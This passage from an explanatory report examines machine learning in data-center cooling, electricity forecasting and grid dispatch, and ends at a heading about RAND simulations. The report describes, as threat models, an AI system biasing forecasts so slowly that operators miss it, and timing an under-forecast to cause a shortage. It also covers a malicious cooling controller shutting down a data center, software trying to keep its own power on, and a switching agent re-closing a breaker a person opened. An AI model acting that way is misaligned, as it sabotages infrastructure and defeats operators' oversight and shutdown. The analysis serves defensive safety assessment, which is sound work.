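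rate of warming = (heat from the chips − heat lost to the room − heat removed by the coolant) ÷ thermal mass

Thermal mass is the energy needed to warm the rack by 1°C. If the pumps stop, the coolant no longer removes heat. Ignoring losses to the room, a hypothetical rack that produces 135 kilowatts and needs 300 kilojoules to warm by 1°C would then warm by 0.45°C a second, or 27°C a minute. The equation treats the whole rack as having one temperature, so it understates how fast the chips would warm.

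In experiments for *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers*, Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia found that a failure of direct liquid cooling could lead to a shutdown in less than a minute. Their servers used ordinary processors, which produce less heat than AI chips. For cooling in general, Uptime Institute's *COOLERCHIPS Kickoff meeting* (2023) says data centers can tolerate failures "for minutes rather than seconds."

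A technician can't diagnose and fix a stopped pump in under a minute, so liquid cooling needs automatic protection, though not necessarily AI. A simple pressure switch can start a second pump, and ICT Today (2025) describes dual pumps with automatic switchover for direct-to-chip systems. Operators are still working out good practice. Davis (2026) writes in *Consensus and confusion in liquid cooling maintenance* that liquid cooling for AI spread faster than standards for operating it.

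### Phaidra's controller for AI chips

Learned control may help more when the pumps are working but the load changes suddenly. In an AI training job, thousands of chips can go from idle to full power within seconds. According to Phaidra (2026), conventional controllers respond three to five minutes late because they act only after the coolant warms up. The coolant absorbs some of the heat, which can smooth out short spikes but also delays the temperature rise that triggers the controllers. If the flow stops, most of the coolant in the loop can't take heat from the chips, so a system that responds slowly to a change in load can still overheat quickly after a pump failure.

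Phaidra's software uses feed-forward control, reading the racks' power consumption and adjusting the coolant distribution unit before the temperature rises. Phaidra says that in tests with NVIDIA and the cloud company CoreWeave, the software cut the response time to under 10 seconds and reduced temperature overshoot by 75 to 80 percent compared with a well-tuned conventional controller.

These are the vendor's own claims, and NVIDIA is also an investor in Phaidra, according to GeekWire. Phaidra's publications give different figures, possibly because they describe different sites. *Liquid Cooling Agent* reports that spikes of 5 to 6°C fell to about 1°C, while *Orchestrating AI factory cooling at gigawatt scale* (2026) reports that spikes of 3 to 5°C fell to less than 0.5°C on a 100-megawatt cluster. The more important problem is that the new controller had the power readings, while the conventional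 one relied on temperature. A fixed rule using the same power readings might have achieved much of the improvement, but Phaidra's announcement does not report a test against one.

Phaidra's *Creating AI agents for gigawatt-scale AI factories with NVIDIA Omniverse DSX Blueprint* (2025) describes training the software first on a digital twin, a detailed simulation of an NVIDIA computing cluster. The software then learned for several hours "without human intervention" on production equipment running real AI workloads. Meta chose to avoid this kind of live learning. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that Phaidra's systems have absolute limits and a manual override, and return the plant to its original controls if the network fails or sensors drift. These safeguards resemble Google's, but Sacra's account is second-hand and does not show how well Phaidra's worked in these tests.

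Phaidra's business case could also make the plant more dependent on its software. Operators now overcool their equipment to leave room for temperature spikes, which wastes energy. Phaidra says steadier temperatures would let them safely use warmer coolant and spend the saved power on computing. But warmer coolant leaves less time to react if the controller fails, so operators would need to know that the fallback controller can cope with the warmer coolant.

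The table compares the three projects. Phaidra and CoreWeave announced in March 2026 that they were extending the software across CoreWeave's liquid-cooled fleet.

| | Meta | Zhan and colleagues | Phaidra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Physics simulator | 15–20 months of records | Simulator, then live equipment |
| What the software sets | Airflow | Fan speeds and water valves | Coolant distribution unit setpoints |
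| Reported result | 20% less supply-fan energy; 4% less water | 14–21% less energy for cooling units, relative to server energy | 75–80% less temperature overshoot |
| Extent of use | Scaled to air-cooled fleet | Trial in two rooms | Production tests; wider rollout under way |

These results show that developers can avoid experimenting on live servers during training, but the first day of real operation still tests whether the simulator or the records were good enough. The results don't show which training method is best, because each project measured something different.

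### Assistants that answer questions

Phaidra also sells Prism, a large language model assistant for data center technicians, which it launched in March (Phaidra, 2026). Prism answers technicians' questions about their equipment, ranks alarms and writes shift reports. In one case Phaidra describes, Prism detected signs of a deteriorating chiller, and the operators who followed up found more than 50 faulty fans.

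Phaidra's *Products overview* describes Prism as recommending actions and the cooling agent as acting in real time, which puts Prism at the second level of authority and the agent at the third. On the same page, Phaidra invites customers to start with Prism and "move to real-time orchestration" with the agents. Google's controller also went from advice to control.

Language models can also control cooling directly, at least in simulation. *LC-Opt* (2025) provides a simulated liquid-cooling system for testing reinforcement learning and language-model agents. Its presentation lists coolant temperature, flow rate and individual valves among the controls.

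### What happens when cooling stops

Air-cooled rooms give people a little more time than liquid-cooled racks. Consider a room that contains 5,000 cubic meters of air and servers producing 1 megawatt of heat. At about 1.2 kilograms per cubic meter, the air weighs 6,000 kilograms. Warming each kilogram by 1°C takes roughly 1 kilojoule, so warming all of it takes 6,000 kilojoules. One megawatt supplies 1,000 kilojoules a second:

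1,000 ÷ 6,000 = 0.17°C a second, or about 10°C a minute

This is an upper bound on how fast the room's average temperature rises, because it leaves out the substantial amount of heat that the walls, floor and equipment absorb. Individual spots can still warm faster than the average, particularly where hot exhaust air flows back into the servers.

Servers also have built-in protections against overheating that do not depend on the cooling controller. As a chip approaches its temperature limit, it slows down, which reduces the heat it produces. *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) puts that point at about 85°C for NVIDIA's V100, an older AI chip, and gives 50 to 72°C as a typical range for AI chips in sustained use. If slowing down isn't enough, the hardware typically switches itself off at a higher limit. A cooling failure will therefore usually stop the computing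 before it destroys the chips.

A faulty or malicious cooling controller could therefore shut down a data center by slowing the pumps or closing valves, if neither the local limits nor the staff stopped it. But, like BCOOLER, it could not use its control of the cooling to keep the servers running after people cut their main power and any backup supply.

That conclusion applies to software that controls only cooling. Phaidra and NVIDIA plan to coordinate cooling, power and computing workloads so that a site can run as a single system. Software with access to all three could control far more than a cooling controller does, depending on which commands the power equipment accepts from it. Read-only access to power measurements would not affect people's ability to cut the supply, but if the software can also operate the switches, the separation between cooling and power no longer protects that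 ability.

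## Machine learning in forecasts of demand and renewable output

One of the most established uses of machine learning on the grid is predicting how much electricity customers will use and how much wind and solar farms will produce. A forecast has the first level of authority, since it can't start a power plant or open a circuit breaker. But large plants can take many hours to start, so people rely on forecasts to choose which ones to run before they know what demand will be.

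### How forecasters predict demand

Forecasts of electricity demand, which the industry calls "load", draw on the calendar, the weather and recent demand. For example, a utility may need to estimate how much power its customers will use at 7 a.m. tomorrow. At that hour a week ago, they used 3,000 MW. Tomorrow should be 4°F colder than that day, and in past winters each degree of cold added about 100 MW, so the estimate rises to 3,400 MW. This morning the same method gave an estimate 50 MW too low, perhaps because a factory has added a shift, so the forecaster adds 50 MW, for a final forecast of 3,450 MW.

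Machine learning can forecast demand from many inputs, working out their weights from past data. ERCOT lists the usual methods. Linear regression, the simplest, gives each input a fixed weight, such as 100 MW per degree. That works badly for temperature over a whole year, because both cold and heat raise demand. A decision tree instead sorts past hours by a series of questions, such as whether it was a weekday or below freezing, and predicts from the hours that match. Random forests and gradient boosting combine many such trees. Neural networks can fit more complicated patterns, and one type, the LSTM, processes data in time order, which helps with trends that build over hours or days.

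The most useful inputs depend on how far ahead the forecast looks.

| How far ahead | Most useful information | What people decide with it |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Live meter readings, satellite images of clouds | Dispatch and the use of reserves |
| A day | Weather forecasts, the calendar | Which plants to start, how much reserve to hold |
| Up to two weeks | Sets of weather forecasts that show a range of outcomes | Fuel purchases, short maintenance |
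| Longer | Typical weather for the season | Long maintenance, seasonal plans |

The two-week limit comes from NESO's *Energy Forecasting Strategy* (2025). NESO, the National Energy System Operator, balances the grid in Great Britain.

Wind and solar output depends on the weather more directly than demand does. The power in the wind rises with the cube of its speed, so if a forecaster expects 10 meters a second and the wind blows at 11, a turbine in the middle of its range produces about a third more than planned. Turbines shut down to protect themselves when the wind exceeds about 25 meters a second. As Storm Amy approached in October 2025, NESO expected up to 8 GW of wind power to cut out this way.

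Solar output depends on the height of the sun, which forecasters know exactly, and on cloud cover, which they have to estimate. Weather models typically update every few hours, too slowly to track individual banks of cloud, so forecasts for the next few hours also use satellite images.

### What a 2 percent error means

The usual measure of a demand forecast is its mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE:

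MAPE = average of (|actual − forecast| ÷ actual) × 100

A forecast of 49,000 MW when demand is 50,000 MW is off by 2 percent, or 1,000 MW, about the output of one large power plant. NESO's *National Electricity Transmission System Status Report* (2026) for one day in February listed 1,300 MW as the largest loss of generation then at risk.

Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) doesn't suit wind forecasts, because wind output can fall close to zero. A forecast of 200 MW when the turbines produce 50 MW is off by 300 percent, though an error of 150 MW hardly matters to a national grid. NESO therefore divides wind errors by the capacity of the wind farms. The average wind error for October 2025 was 4.33 percent by this measure, which can't be compared with a 4.33 percent error in demand.

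Both measures also omit the direction of the error. A forecast that alternates between 1,000 MW too high and 1,000 MW too low has about the same MAPE as one that is 1,000 MW too high every day. But the second is biased, and a utility that relies on it will start an unneeded plant every morning. Detecting a bias requires averaging the errors with their signs.

### From a forecast to power plants and reserves

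Suppose a grid operator's forecast for tomorrow evening is 50,000 MW of demand and 8,000 MW of wind and solar output. Other plants must then supply 42,000 MW, and the operator might hold another 2,000 MW in reserve. If demand is 1,000 MW higher than forecast, the reserve covers it, but only half the reserve is left if a plant then fails. If demand is 1,000 MW lower, some plants have burned fuel unnecessarily. Dispatch software uses the forecast as an input, so forecast errors affect the instructions that plants receive.

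Operators have usually sized reserves with cautious rules based on past errors. NESO and the Smith Institute, a British mathematics consultancy, built a tool that uses machine learning to recommend, a day ahead, how much reserve to hold in each half hour. It can recommend less when the weather is settled and forecasts are reliable. NESO's *Dynamic Reserve Setting innovation project seeks to reduce balancing costs* reported an average reduction of 300 MW in initial results. NESO later estimated the potential reduction at 400 MW and the savings at £2.5 million a month. In November 2025 it was still bringing the tool into routine use.

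This tool makes recommendations, so it has the second level of authority. NESO's control room insisted that every recommendation come with an explanation. The Smith Institute's *National Energy System Operator* describes a dashboard where staff can change the recommendation and see how much risk they would take on.

MISO, the system operator for much of the American Midwest, uses machine-learned forecasts of uncertainty to set the reserve requirements in its electricity market, according to *Dynamic reserve data driven and market based uncertainty management for grid operations* (2026).

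### Forecasts in use in Texas, South Carolina and Britain

ERCOT runs two machine learning tools that update every hour and forecast up to a week ahead. One forecasts how much energy Texas's batteries will hold, and the other forecasts the demand of large flexible loads, big customers that can change their consumption. Each tool averages the results of seven models, which the software retrains every day on the previous ten days of data.

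In a typical week, the flexible-load forecast was off by an average of 185 MW, or 6.6 percent. Between 4 and 7 p.m., the average error was 449 MW, or 16 percent. ERCOT does not explain the evening errors, but some of these customers probably switch off when prices rise. ERCOT lists better forecasts of price-responsive demand among possible future uses of machine learning.

The percentages may also understate the errors. MAPE requires dividing each error by the load in that hour, but ERCOT seems to have used a fixed base of about 2,800 MW, because dividing each error in megawatts by its percentage gives that figure at every time of day. If these customers use less power in the evening, the true evening percentage is higher than 16.

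Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, has so far published expectations but no results. In September 2026 it announced it was deploying WeatherNext 2, a Google weather model that produces hundreds of possible forecasts in under a minute and forecasts up to 15 days ahead. Its chief financial officer, Tami Wilson, said in Google Cloud's announcement (2026) that a one-degree error on the coldest winter day can cost the utility up to $100,000 an hour in emergency power purchases. According to Utility Dive, she told reporters that one degree changes demand by about 100 MW. Together, these figures imply a price of about $1,000 per megawatt-hour.

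Google says the target is to save up to $3 million a year, the equivalent of avoiding 30 of those worst hours. A Google executive said conventional weather models work well for the first 24 to 48 hours and then lose accuracy. If so, the new model should help most with decisions Santee Cooper makes several days ahead. Wilson said responsibility and risk management would stay with people, though the utility did not immediately say which processes it would automate.

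Open Climate Fix, a nonprofit, worked with Britain's grid operator, NESO, on a solar forecast called Quartz, which combines satellite images, weather forecasts and live readings from solar panels. The developers trained an early version on data from 2020 and tested it on data from 2021. For forecasts up to two hours ahead, its average error was 233 MW, compared with 650 MW for the model NESO was using in 2021, according to NESO's *Solar PV Nowcasting* (2026). A later version had errors 38 to 39 percent below those of the two forecasts then in use. One of those two forecasts was off by 1 GW on 23 percent of days, compared with 5 percent of days for Quartz.

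Open Climate Fix's *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* (2025) calls the tool "2.8 times more accurate" than its predecessors. That matches the 2021 test (650 divided by 233). The later comparison gives about 1.6 times, which is still a large improvement. It is a better guide to what the control room gained, because NESO's own forecasts had changed too. The savings in pounds are estimates from rules of thumb.

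The sources disagree about how closely Quartz is tied into operations. Open Climate Fix describes it as fully integrated, from day-ahead scheduling to real-time control. NESO wrote in the same month that it used third-party forecasts only for reference and that none fed its control center's systems, though it also listed the Open Climate Fix forecast as available on its forecasting platform. Engineers appear at least to consult it, since NESO displayed it on a large screen in the control room for more than two years and staff looked at it daily.

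### Where forecasts fail

British electricity demand remains hard to predict, even though solar forecasts have improved. In October 2025, the day-ahead demand forecast was off by an average of 711 MW, compared with a five-year October average of 588 MW. NESO expects errors to keep growing until at least 2030, as wind and solar capacity roughly doubles.

Solar panels on rooftops and at other small sites cause many of the forecast errors, because the system operator can't meter most of them directly. If customers use 30 GW and these panels supply 8 GW of it, the grid has to deliver only 22 GW. When clouds halve the panels' output, demand on the grid rises by 4 GW, even though customers are using no more electricity. The largest error of October 2025 was 3.8 GW, early on a Sunday afternoon, and NESO listed solar forecasting among the causes on each of the month's three worst days.

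Nobody knows exactly how much power solar panels produced, even after the fact. The developers of Quartz relied on estimates from a service called PVLive and found that its regional estimates did not add up to its national one.

Unusual weather is a problem for any model that learns from the past. ERCOT's ten-day training window lets its software adjust quickly when a new customer connects, but on the first freezing night of winter the software has no recent example of a freeze. ERCOT adds a separate neural network for some extreme conditions. Even decades of data would have included few examples of cold like that of February 2021 in Texas. Smaller irregularities can also cause errors. NESO's trained models need time to readjust after the clocks change, and a leap day broke some of the code behind Quartz.

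Customers' habits are changing, and the Alan Turing Institute's *Short-term forecasting in low-carbon energy systems* describes demand as increasingly flexible and less predictable. British retailers now offer free electricity for a couple of hours at short notice, which weather models can't predict. A forecast of a shortage can also prove wrong because it raises prices, which leads some customers to use less electricity and prevents the shortage.

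Data centers add demand that depends little on the weather or the time of day. Cooling varies with the outdoor temperature, but the computers' consumption depends on which jobs are running, and a large training job can start or stop at any hour. MISO cites large AI loads as one reason it needed a new way to set reserves. The obvious remedy is for the people who schedule the computing to tell the system operator when a large job will start, since more weather data won't help much.

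### Independent forecasts and human judgment

Comparing several forecasts can reveal a bad one, provided they don't share the same flaw. ERCOT's seven models use different methods, but all are trained on the same ten days of data, so averaging their forecasts won't remove errors caused by that data. For a long time, NESO bought its weather forecasts from a single supplier. It now calls that arrangement "a critical and single source of error" and has started using more than one supplier.

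Forecasts from different companies can be wrong at the same time. In October 2025, NESO repeatedly had to revise its solar forecasts by more than 3 GW within a day, and it saw the same difficulties in several outside forecasts.

NESO also employs forecasters who interpret the results for the control room. They can account for factors a model has no data on, such as a retailer's free-electricity offer. NESO presents its forecasts alongside actual demand at a weekly public forum, so outsiders can see the errors too.

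Records of how software reached a forecast are less dependable. On September 17, 2026, New York's utility regulator gave electric, gas and water companies 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026), an expert said that most utilities could not reconstruct what information an AI system had used or why it acted as it did.

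### What a biased forecast could do

A forecasting program that cannot operate any grid equipment could still influence the grid by consistently erring in one direction. A demand forecast that is too low leaves too few plants running, while one that is too high wastes fuel and moves money between buyers and sellers of power. The program's influence depends on the size of the bias and how long it goes unnoticed.

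Staff would notice a large error within hours, because meters show actual demand throughout the day. On October 3, 2025, during Storm Amy, NESO's day-ahead wind forecast was off by 5.8 GW, more than four times the largest generation loss in its February report. Updated forecasts that day were much more accurate. Despite this error and the 3.8 GW error in the demand forecast, the grid's frequency never stayed more than 0.3 Hz from its target for more than a minute that month.

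That is good evidence that a well-run grid can absorb large forecast errors when it has spare plants to call on. It is weaker evidence for a freezing evening when every available plant is already running. If operators notice the error at noon but the only spare plant cannot start until midnight, that plant cannot help meet the evening's demand.

A small, constant bias could go undetected for much longer. NESO's average absolute error of 711 MW implies a standard deviation of about 890 MW if the errors follow a bell curve. If each day counts as one independent reading and an analyst becomes suspicious when the average signed error reaches twice its standard error, the wait in days is (2 × 890 ÷ bias)², with the bias in MW.

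| Constant bias | Days until it stands out |
|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | 3 |
| 500 MW | 13 |
| 200 MW | 79 |
| 100 MW | 317 |

These figures are rough, and an analyst who compared the forecast with a better one would find the bias sooner, but slow detection is realistic. Most of the pricing anomalies ERCOT has found in its real-time market came from wrong input data, and some such problems could go undetected for more than six months. A trader who knew about a bias of 100 or 200 MW could profit from it. The bias would rarely threaten supply, because it is small compared with the reserves operators already hold for ordinary errors.

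A program with the goal of causing a shortage would be more likely to succeed if it forecast accurately all year and then predicted too little demand for the coldest evening. Neither MAPE nor the average signed error would give any warning. An independent forecast from a different weather source might, since it would differ on the day itself, and so might a forecaster who knows the usual demand in such cold. Published accounts of these tools describe no real case of this kind. Causing a shortage this way would require software that can recognize the right day and plan for it, which a model that only fits demand to past weather does not do.

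Reserve gives weaker protection against forecast errors if the forecasting software also sets the amount of reserve. A model that underestimates both demand and the uncertainty in its forecast would leave too few plants running and too little reserve to cover the shortfall. NESO's plan to run its reserve tool alongside the old one for up to a year addresses this risk only during the trial. A minimum reserve that people set without the model would protect the grid for longer.

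Even if software succeeded in biasing a forecast, this would not help it keep its own power on. At worst the bias would cause a shortage, and in a shortage utilities disconnect customers. If the biased forecast delayed detection of the shortage until too late, under-frequency relays would still shed load, because they respond to measured frequency and don't use the forecast.

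## Machine learning in grid dispatch

Dispatch turns a demand forecast into instructions for individual power plants. In large electricity markets, software repeats the calculation about every five minutes and sends each plant a new target electronically. Dispatchers supervise the software, correct its inputs and sometimes give a plant a different instruction, but they don't choose each target. Conventional dispatch software therefore reached the third level of authority long ago, without machine learning. Machine learning would replace a calculation that engineers can follow step by step with one they can judge only by its results.

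### The dispatch calculation

The software looks for the lowest total cost:

total cost per hour = sum over all plants of (price per megawatt-hour × output in megawatts)

It has to respect four constraints:

1. Total output equals demand plus the losses in the wires.
2. Each plant stays between its minimum and maximum output.
3. No line carries more than its limit.
4. No line would exceed its limit after the failure of any one line or plant on a list that engineers have drawn up.

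Suppose plant 1, in town A, offers up to 300 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour, and plant 2, in town B, offers up to 200 MW at $50. Customers in B need 350 MW, and a line connects the two towns.

| | Plant 1 | Plant 2 | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No line limit | 300 MW | 50 MW | $8,500 |
| 250 MW line | 250 MW | 100 MW | $10,000 |

The line limit costs $1,500 an hour. It is easy to prove that $10,000 is the best possible result, because plant 1 is cheaper and the full line can't carry any more of its power. One more megawatt of line capacity would save $30 an hour, the difference between the two prices. Conventional solvers can give the same kind of proof for the simplified equations that markets use, even on a grid as large as ERCOT's, which has about 1,250 generating units.

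The fourth constraint often matters most. Suppose two lines connect A and B, each with a limit of 250 MW. Together they can carry all 300 MW from plant 1, but if one failed, the other would be 50 MW over its limit. The software therefore holds plant 1 at 250 MW even when both lines are working, and the $1,500 an hour pays for protection against a line failure. Losing plant 1 would be worse, because plant 2 has only 100 MW to spare and B would be 150 MW short. A real operator would need reserves from somewhere else.

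Large grids have long lists of possible failures. MISO checks about 10,000 of them every few minutes, which adds up to more than a billion checks a year, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *From Vision to Reality*.

### Why the physics takes time

Operators can't choose the route that power takes. It divides among all the available lines according to their electrical properties. For a single line, ignoring losses:

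power = (voltage at A × voltage at B ÷ reactance) × sin(angle)

Reactance measures how strongly the line opposes alternating current, and the angle is how far the voltage wave at B lags behind the wave at A. Each voltage depends on its neighbors, so software has to guess all of them, calculate how far the result is from balancing, correct the guess and repeat. Engineers call this calculation AC power flow, and the standard method is Newton–Raphson.

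A faster shortcut, confusingly called the DC approximation, treats every voltage as normal and uses the angle in place of its sine. This makes the equations linear, so software can solve them in one pass. The substitution overstates the power by 0.5 percent at 10 degrees and by almost 5 percent at 30 degrees. The shortcut also can't show whether voltages are too low, because it assumes they are normal.

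Operators thus have a slow method that gives a complete answer and a fast one that leaves things out. Most research on machine learning for dispatch aims to produce the complete answer almost as quickly as the fast one produces its answer.

### Approximating the solver

Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues (2026), in *GENCO*, present a neural network that learned from solutions conventional solvers had already computed. IBM Research developed it with the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec and several universities. GENCO represents the grid as a set of points, called buses, where lines, plants and customers connect. It works in four steps:

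1. The network predicts the voltage and angle at every bus.
2. Ordinary physical equations turn those predictions into a flow on each line.
3. The program adds up the power entering and leaving each bus. Any power left over is an error.
4. The network receives the errors and adjusts its prediction, and the cycle repeats a fixed number of times.

GENCO solved power flow up to 30 times faster than Newton–Raphson, but took about twice as long as the DC approximation. It found low-cost dispatches up to 81 times faster than a conventional solver. According to Brookhaven National Laboratory, these dispatches cost at most 0.3 percent more than the minimum, a difference that would be at most $30 an hour in the two-town example.

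Speed comparisons between neural networks and conventional solvers need care because the two may run on different hardware. Puech and colleagues criticize earlier studies for running neural networks on highly parallel graphics chips (GPUs) but the conventional solver on a single processor core. Conventional solvers can also run on GPUs. T&D World's *envelio Aims to Accelerate Simulation, Reduce Grid Interconnection Backlog through 'Physics-First' Software* reports a vendor's claim that its physics-based GPU solver is at least as fast as AI estimates and up to 20,000 times faster than desktop tools. The vendor is promoting its own product, but if the claim is even roughly right, some of the speed credited to machine learning comes from the hardware.

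GENCO's accuracy depends heavily on which grid it is tested on. Puech and colleagues trained it on a standard 118-bus grid and then tested it on two others. The table gives the average power left over at each bus in megavolt-amperes, a unit close to the megawatt.

| Test | GENCO | Newton–Raphson |
|---|---|---|
| Training grid, normal conditions | 0.27 | 0.0004 |
| Training grid, close to instability | 22 | 0.0005 |
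| Unfamiliar grid, 57 buses | 49 | 0.0001 |
| Unfamiliar grid, 500 buses | 870 | 0.001 |

In normal conditions on the familiar grid, the average error is about 0.3 percent of the power at a typical bus, which is good enough for many studies. Close to instability, where operators most need a reliable answer, the error is about 80 times larger. Training on more of these difficult cases reduced the errors there but increased them in ordinary conditions. GENCO did better on average than the other neural networks compared. But all the networks, including GENCO, had worst-case errors that often exceeded several times the average power at a bus, and Puech and colleagues have not yet determined how common such errors are.

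GENCO can also estimate the current state of the grid from incomplete measurements, and it always returns an answer, even when conventional software fails to find one. This is useful when a faulty meter causes the failure. But the failure is also a warning that something is wrong with the data or the grid, and operators would miss it if they saw only GENCO's estimate.

### Checking the answer against the physics

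In the two-town example, suppose a learned model proposes 260 MW from plant 1 and 90 MW from plant 2. Supply equals demand, and the cost is $9,700 an hour. Judged by cost alone, this dispatch looks better than the true optimum, which costs $300 an hour more, but it puts the line 10 MW over its limit. The cheapest dispatch usually sits right at one or more limits, so even a small error can make it exceed them.

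Checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Software can put the predicted voltages into the physical equations once, add up the flows and compare them with the limits. Engineers still have to build in every check. GENCO's internal corrections, for example, respond only to power imbalances, not to overloaded lines. Checking the limits also doesn't show whether a dispatch is the cheapest. A proposal of 240 and 110 MW would pass, though it wastes $300 an hour.

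GENCO's developers recommend using it with a conventional solver. GENCO would evaluate most cases, automatic checks would flag the suspicious or critical ones, and the conventional solver would handle those. The developers tested GENCO on a year of SCADA data from Hydro-Québec's 1,200-bus network but do not present it as a replacement for the tools in real-time operation. François Mirallès of Hydro-Québec's research center called the test "a necessary first step."

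A more cautious approach is to give the conventional solver a better starting guess. The solver still produces the final answer, so a poor guess mainly slows it down. In *GridSFM* (2026), a Microsoft model used this approach to make the solver 1.66 times faster. This is much less than GENCO's 81-fold speedup, though the two figures come from different tests.

Learned models can also screen possible failures. Microsoft's *GridFM* reports that the same model separates cases that have a workable dispatch from those that don't with a balanced accuracy of 95.3 percent, which is the average of the success rates on the two groups. Suppose a screening tool had that success rate on both groups, and 100 of the 10,000 failures on an operator's list were dangerous. It would send about 560 cases to the conventional solver instead of 10,000, and miss about 5 of the dangerous ones. Engineers could make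 it more cautious, but it would then raise more false alarms. A control room that now checks every failure on its list, even if only with the DC approximation, would have to decide whether checking some of them more accurately is worth missing others.

### Choosing which lines to switch

Operators can also relieve an overloaded line by opening or closing circuit breakers to reroute power, which costs almost nothing compared with running a more expensive plant.

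Switching off a line can increase the power a grid can deliver. Suppose an older line with a limit of 100 MW runs beside the 250 MW line between A and B. Both have the same reactance, so power divides equally between them, and the older line is full when the pair carries 200 MW. Plant 2 has to supply the other 150 MW, and the total cost is $11,500 an hour. If the operator switches off the older line, the newer one can carry 250 MW alone. The cost falls to $10,000 an hour, but town B then depends on a single line.

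Finding the best arrangement of substation connections is hard because there are so many. Many substations have two busbars, the heavy conductors that everything else connects to, and staff can move each connection from one bar to the other. A substation with six connections has 32 distinct arrangements. Ten such substations together have 32¹⁰ arrangements, or about a million billion.

RTE, which runs the French transmission grid, set up the "Learning to Run a Power Network" competitions to test whether reinforcement learning could search these arrangements. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) describes them as annual from 2019 to 2023. Each entry controlled a simulated grid as demand and renewable output changed, and had to prevent overloaded lines from causing a blackout. The winning entries of 2019 introduced methods that later ones kept, such as doing nothing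 until a line came close to its limit and simulating the most promising actions before choosing one. Programs that relied on expert rules instead of reinforcement learning also reached the top three several times.

Zetto and colleagues compared several methods on the 14-substation grid from the first competition. A perfect run lasted 8,064 steps, or 28 days at the simulator's five-minute intervals.

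| Controller | Average days before failure |
|---|---|
| Basic reinforcement learning (DQN) | 0.3 |
| No action at all | 2.9 |
| Reinforcement learning that adjusts power plants | 5.8 |
| Reinforcement learning that switches lines | 11.3 |
| The same method, refined and combined with expert rules | 25.7 |
| Search through future actions, modeled on AlphaZero | 27.6 |

The weakest learned controller did worse than leaving the grid alone. The best was based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, and ran up to 250 simulations before choosing an action. It did best with a reward based only on whether the grid survived. A reward that combined several goals cut the average to about 16 days. Zetto and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning needs some expert rules.

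An average of 27.6 days is impressive, but it means some runs still ended in a blackout. It also averages each training run's best result, so it somewhat overstates typical performance. Real transmission networks have thousands of nodes, so they have far more possible arrangements.

The competitions seem to have led toward tools that advise operators rather than control the grid automatically. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a 2021 presentation by RTE and EPRI, an American research institute, that described the goal as a "control center digital assistant." La Javaness, a French company that won recognition in 2023, is turning its prototype into an assistant for dispatchers. *The Evolution of Grid Operations* says the aim is "not to replace operators." The competition agents were probably not in routine use by 2025, when Leyli-abadi and colleagues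 found that engineers still relieved overloaded lines mostly by hand.

Line switching matters more for AI safety than the other uses of machine learning in dispatch. A dispatch program can only raise or lower the output of power plants, but a switching agent with direct control would operate circuit breakers, including some that people might need to cut off a large customer. It could even close a breaker that a person had just opened, unless someone had locked it or the control system blocked the command. An agent that only recommends switching could not operate breakers itself.

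### Grid foundation models and the thousandfold speedup

GENCO is part of a larger effort to build foundation models for the grid, which learn from many grids and conditions so that engineers can adapt them to different tasks. The GridFM community behind it has more than 200 member organizations. Its leader, Hendrik Hamann, is chief AI scientist for innovation, science and security at Brookhaven, a US government laboratory.

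Hamann told a federal summit in July 2026 that studies of how to connect new data centers used to take months or years, and "now we can do it literally in minutes." Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Stony Brook AI Expert Highlights Grid Innovation at Genesis Mission Summit* reports speedups of up to 1,000 times for "some analyses." At that maximum speedup, a month of computing would take 43 minutes, and a year would take almost nine hours.

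Planners use these studies to decide years ahead what to build and where, not to set power plants' output for the next five minutes. Faster power-flow models would also remove only part of the delay, because they don't correct deficient applications to connect to the grid. POWER Magazine cites grid operators' estimate that 80 to 90 percent of developers' applications are deficient.

Other published figures are lower, partly because they measure different things.

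| Speedup | What it refers to | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 times | "Some analyses," such as connection studies | Brookhaven National Laboratory |
| 100 times | Power-flow calculations | POWER Magazine |
| Up to 81 times | Finding a low-cost dispatch | Puech and colleagues |
| Up to 30 times | Power flow | Puech and colleagues |
| 1.66 times | Conventional solver with a learned starting guess | *GridSFM* |

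The US Department of Energy aims to make grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster, according to R&D World's *As U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS*. The figures from Puech and colleagues are the most useful for dispatch, because they describe the method and compare it with named solvers. The thousandfold figure may be accurate for a particular study, but Brookhaven's announcement doesn't identify the calculation the researchers timed or what they compared it with.

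In September 2026 the department awarded the project $14.2 million over three years. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* gives the goal as simulating a billion scenarios in 24 hours, close to the number of failure checks MISO runs in a year. The partners include New York's system operator and several utilities. Officials said the model could also help utilities decide how to use their wind, solar and conventional plants, according to Newsday. That use would be closer to dispatch, but the researchers are still developing the model.

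### What operators use now

ERCOT lists two current uses of machine learning: forecasting tools for batteries and large flexible loads, and a program that looks for errors in market prices. It includes better dispatch of energy resources among the potential uses. ERCOT still uses conventional optimization to decide how much each Texas plant should produce.

Reinforcement learning is further from use in grid control rooms than the number of papers about it might suggest. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that researchers rarely train it on real equipment, and then mostly in low-risk settings such as building energy management. For grids, they mostly use simulators. The hard part is guaranteeing an action's effects on voltages and line flows, as it was with water temperatures for BCOOLER. Su and colleagues add that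 software that provably stays within a limit in a simulator may still violate it on the real grid, because the simulator is never exact.

China's big state-owned grid companies also promote AI for dispatch, but that description doesn't show how much authority the software has. A dispatch center forecasts demand, handles faults and orders switching as well as setting plants' output, and software could help with any of these jobs without controlling anything. To place a Chinese system on the four-level scale, an outsider would need to know whether its output goes to a dispatcher's screen or straight to equipment, and whether a person has to approve it first. Huawei Cloud entered the 2020 line-switching competition, but success in simulation doesn't show who operates breakers in China.

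### What RAND's simulations found

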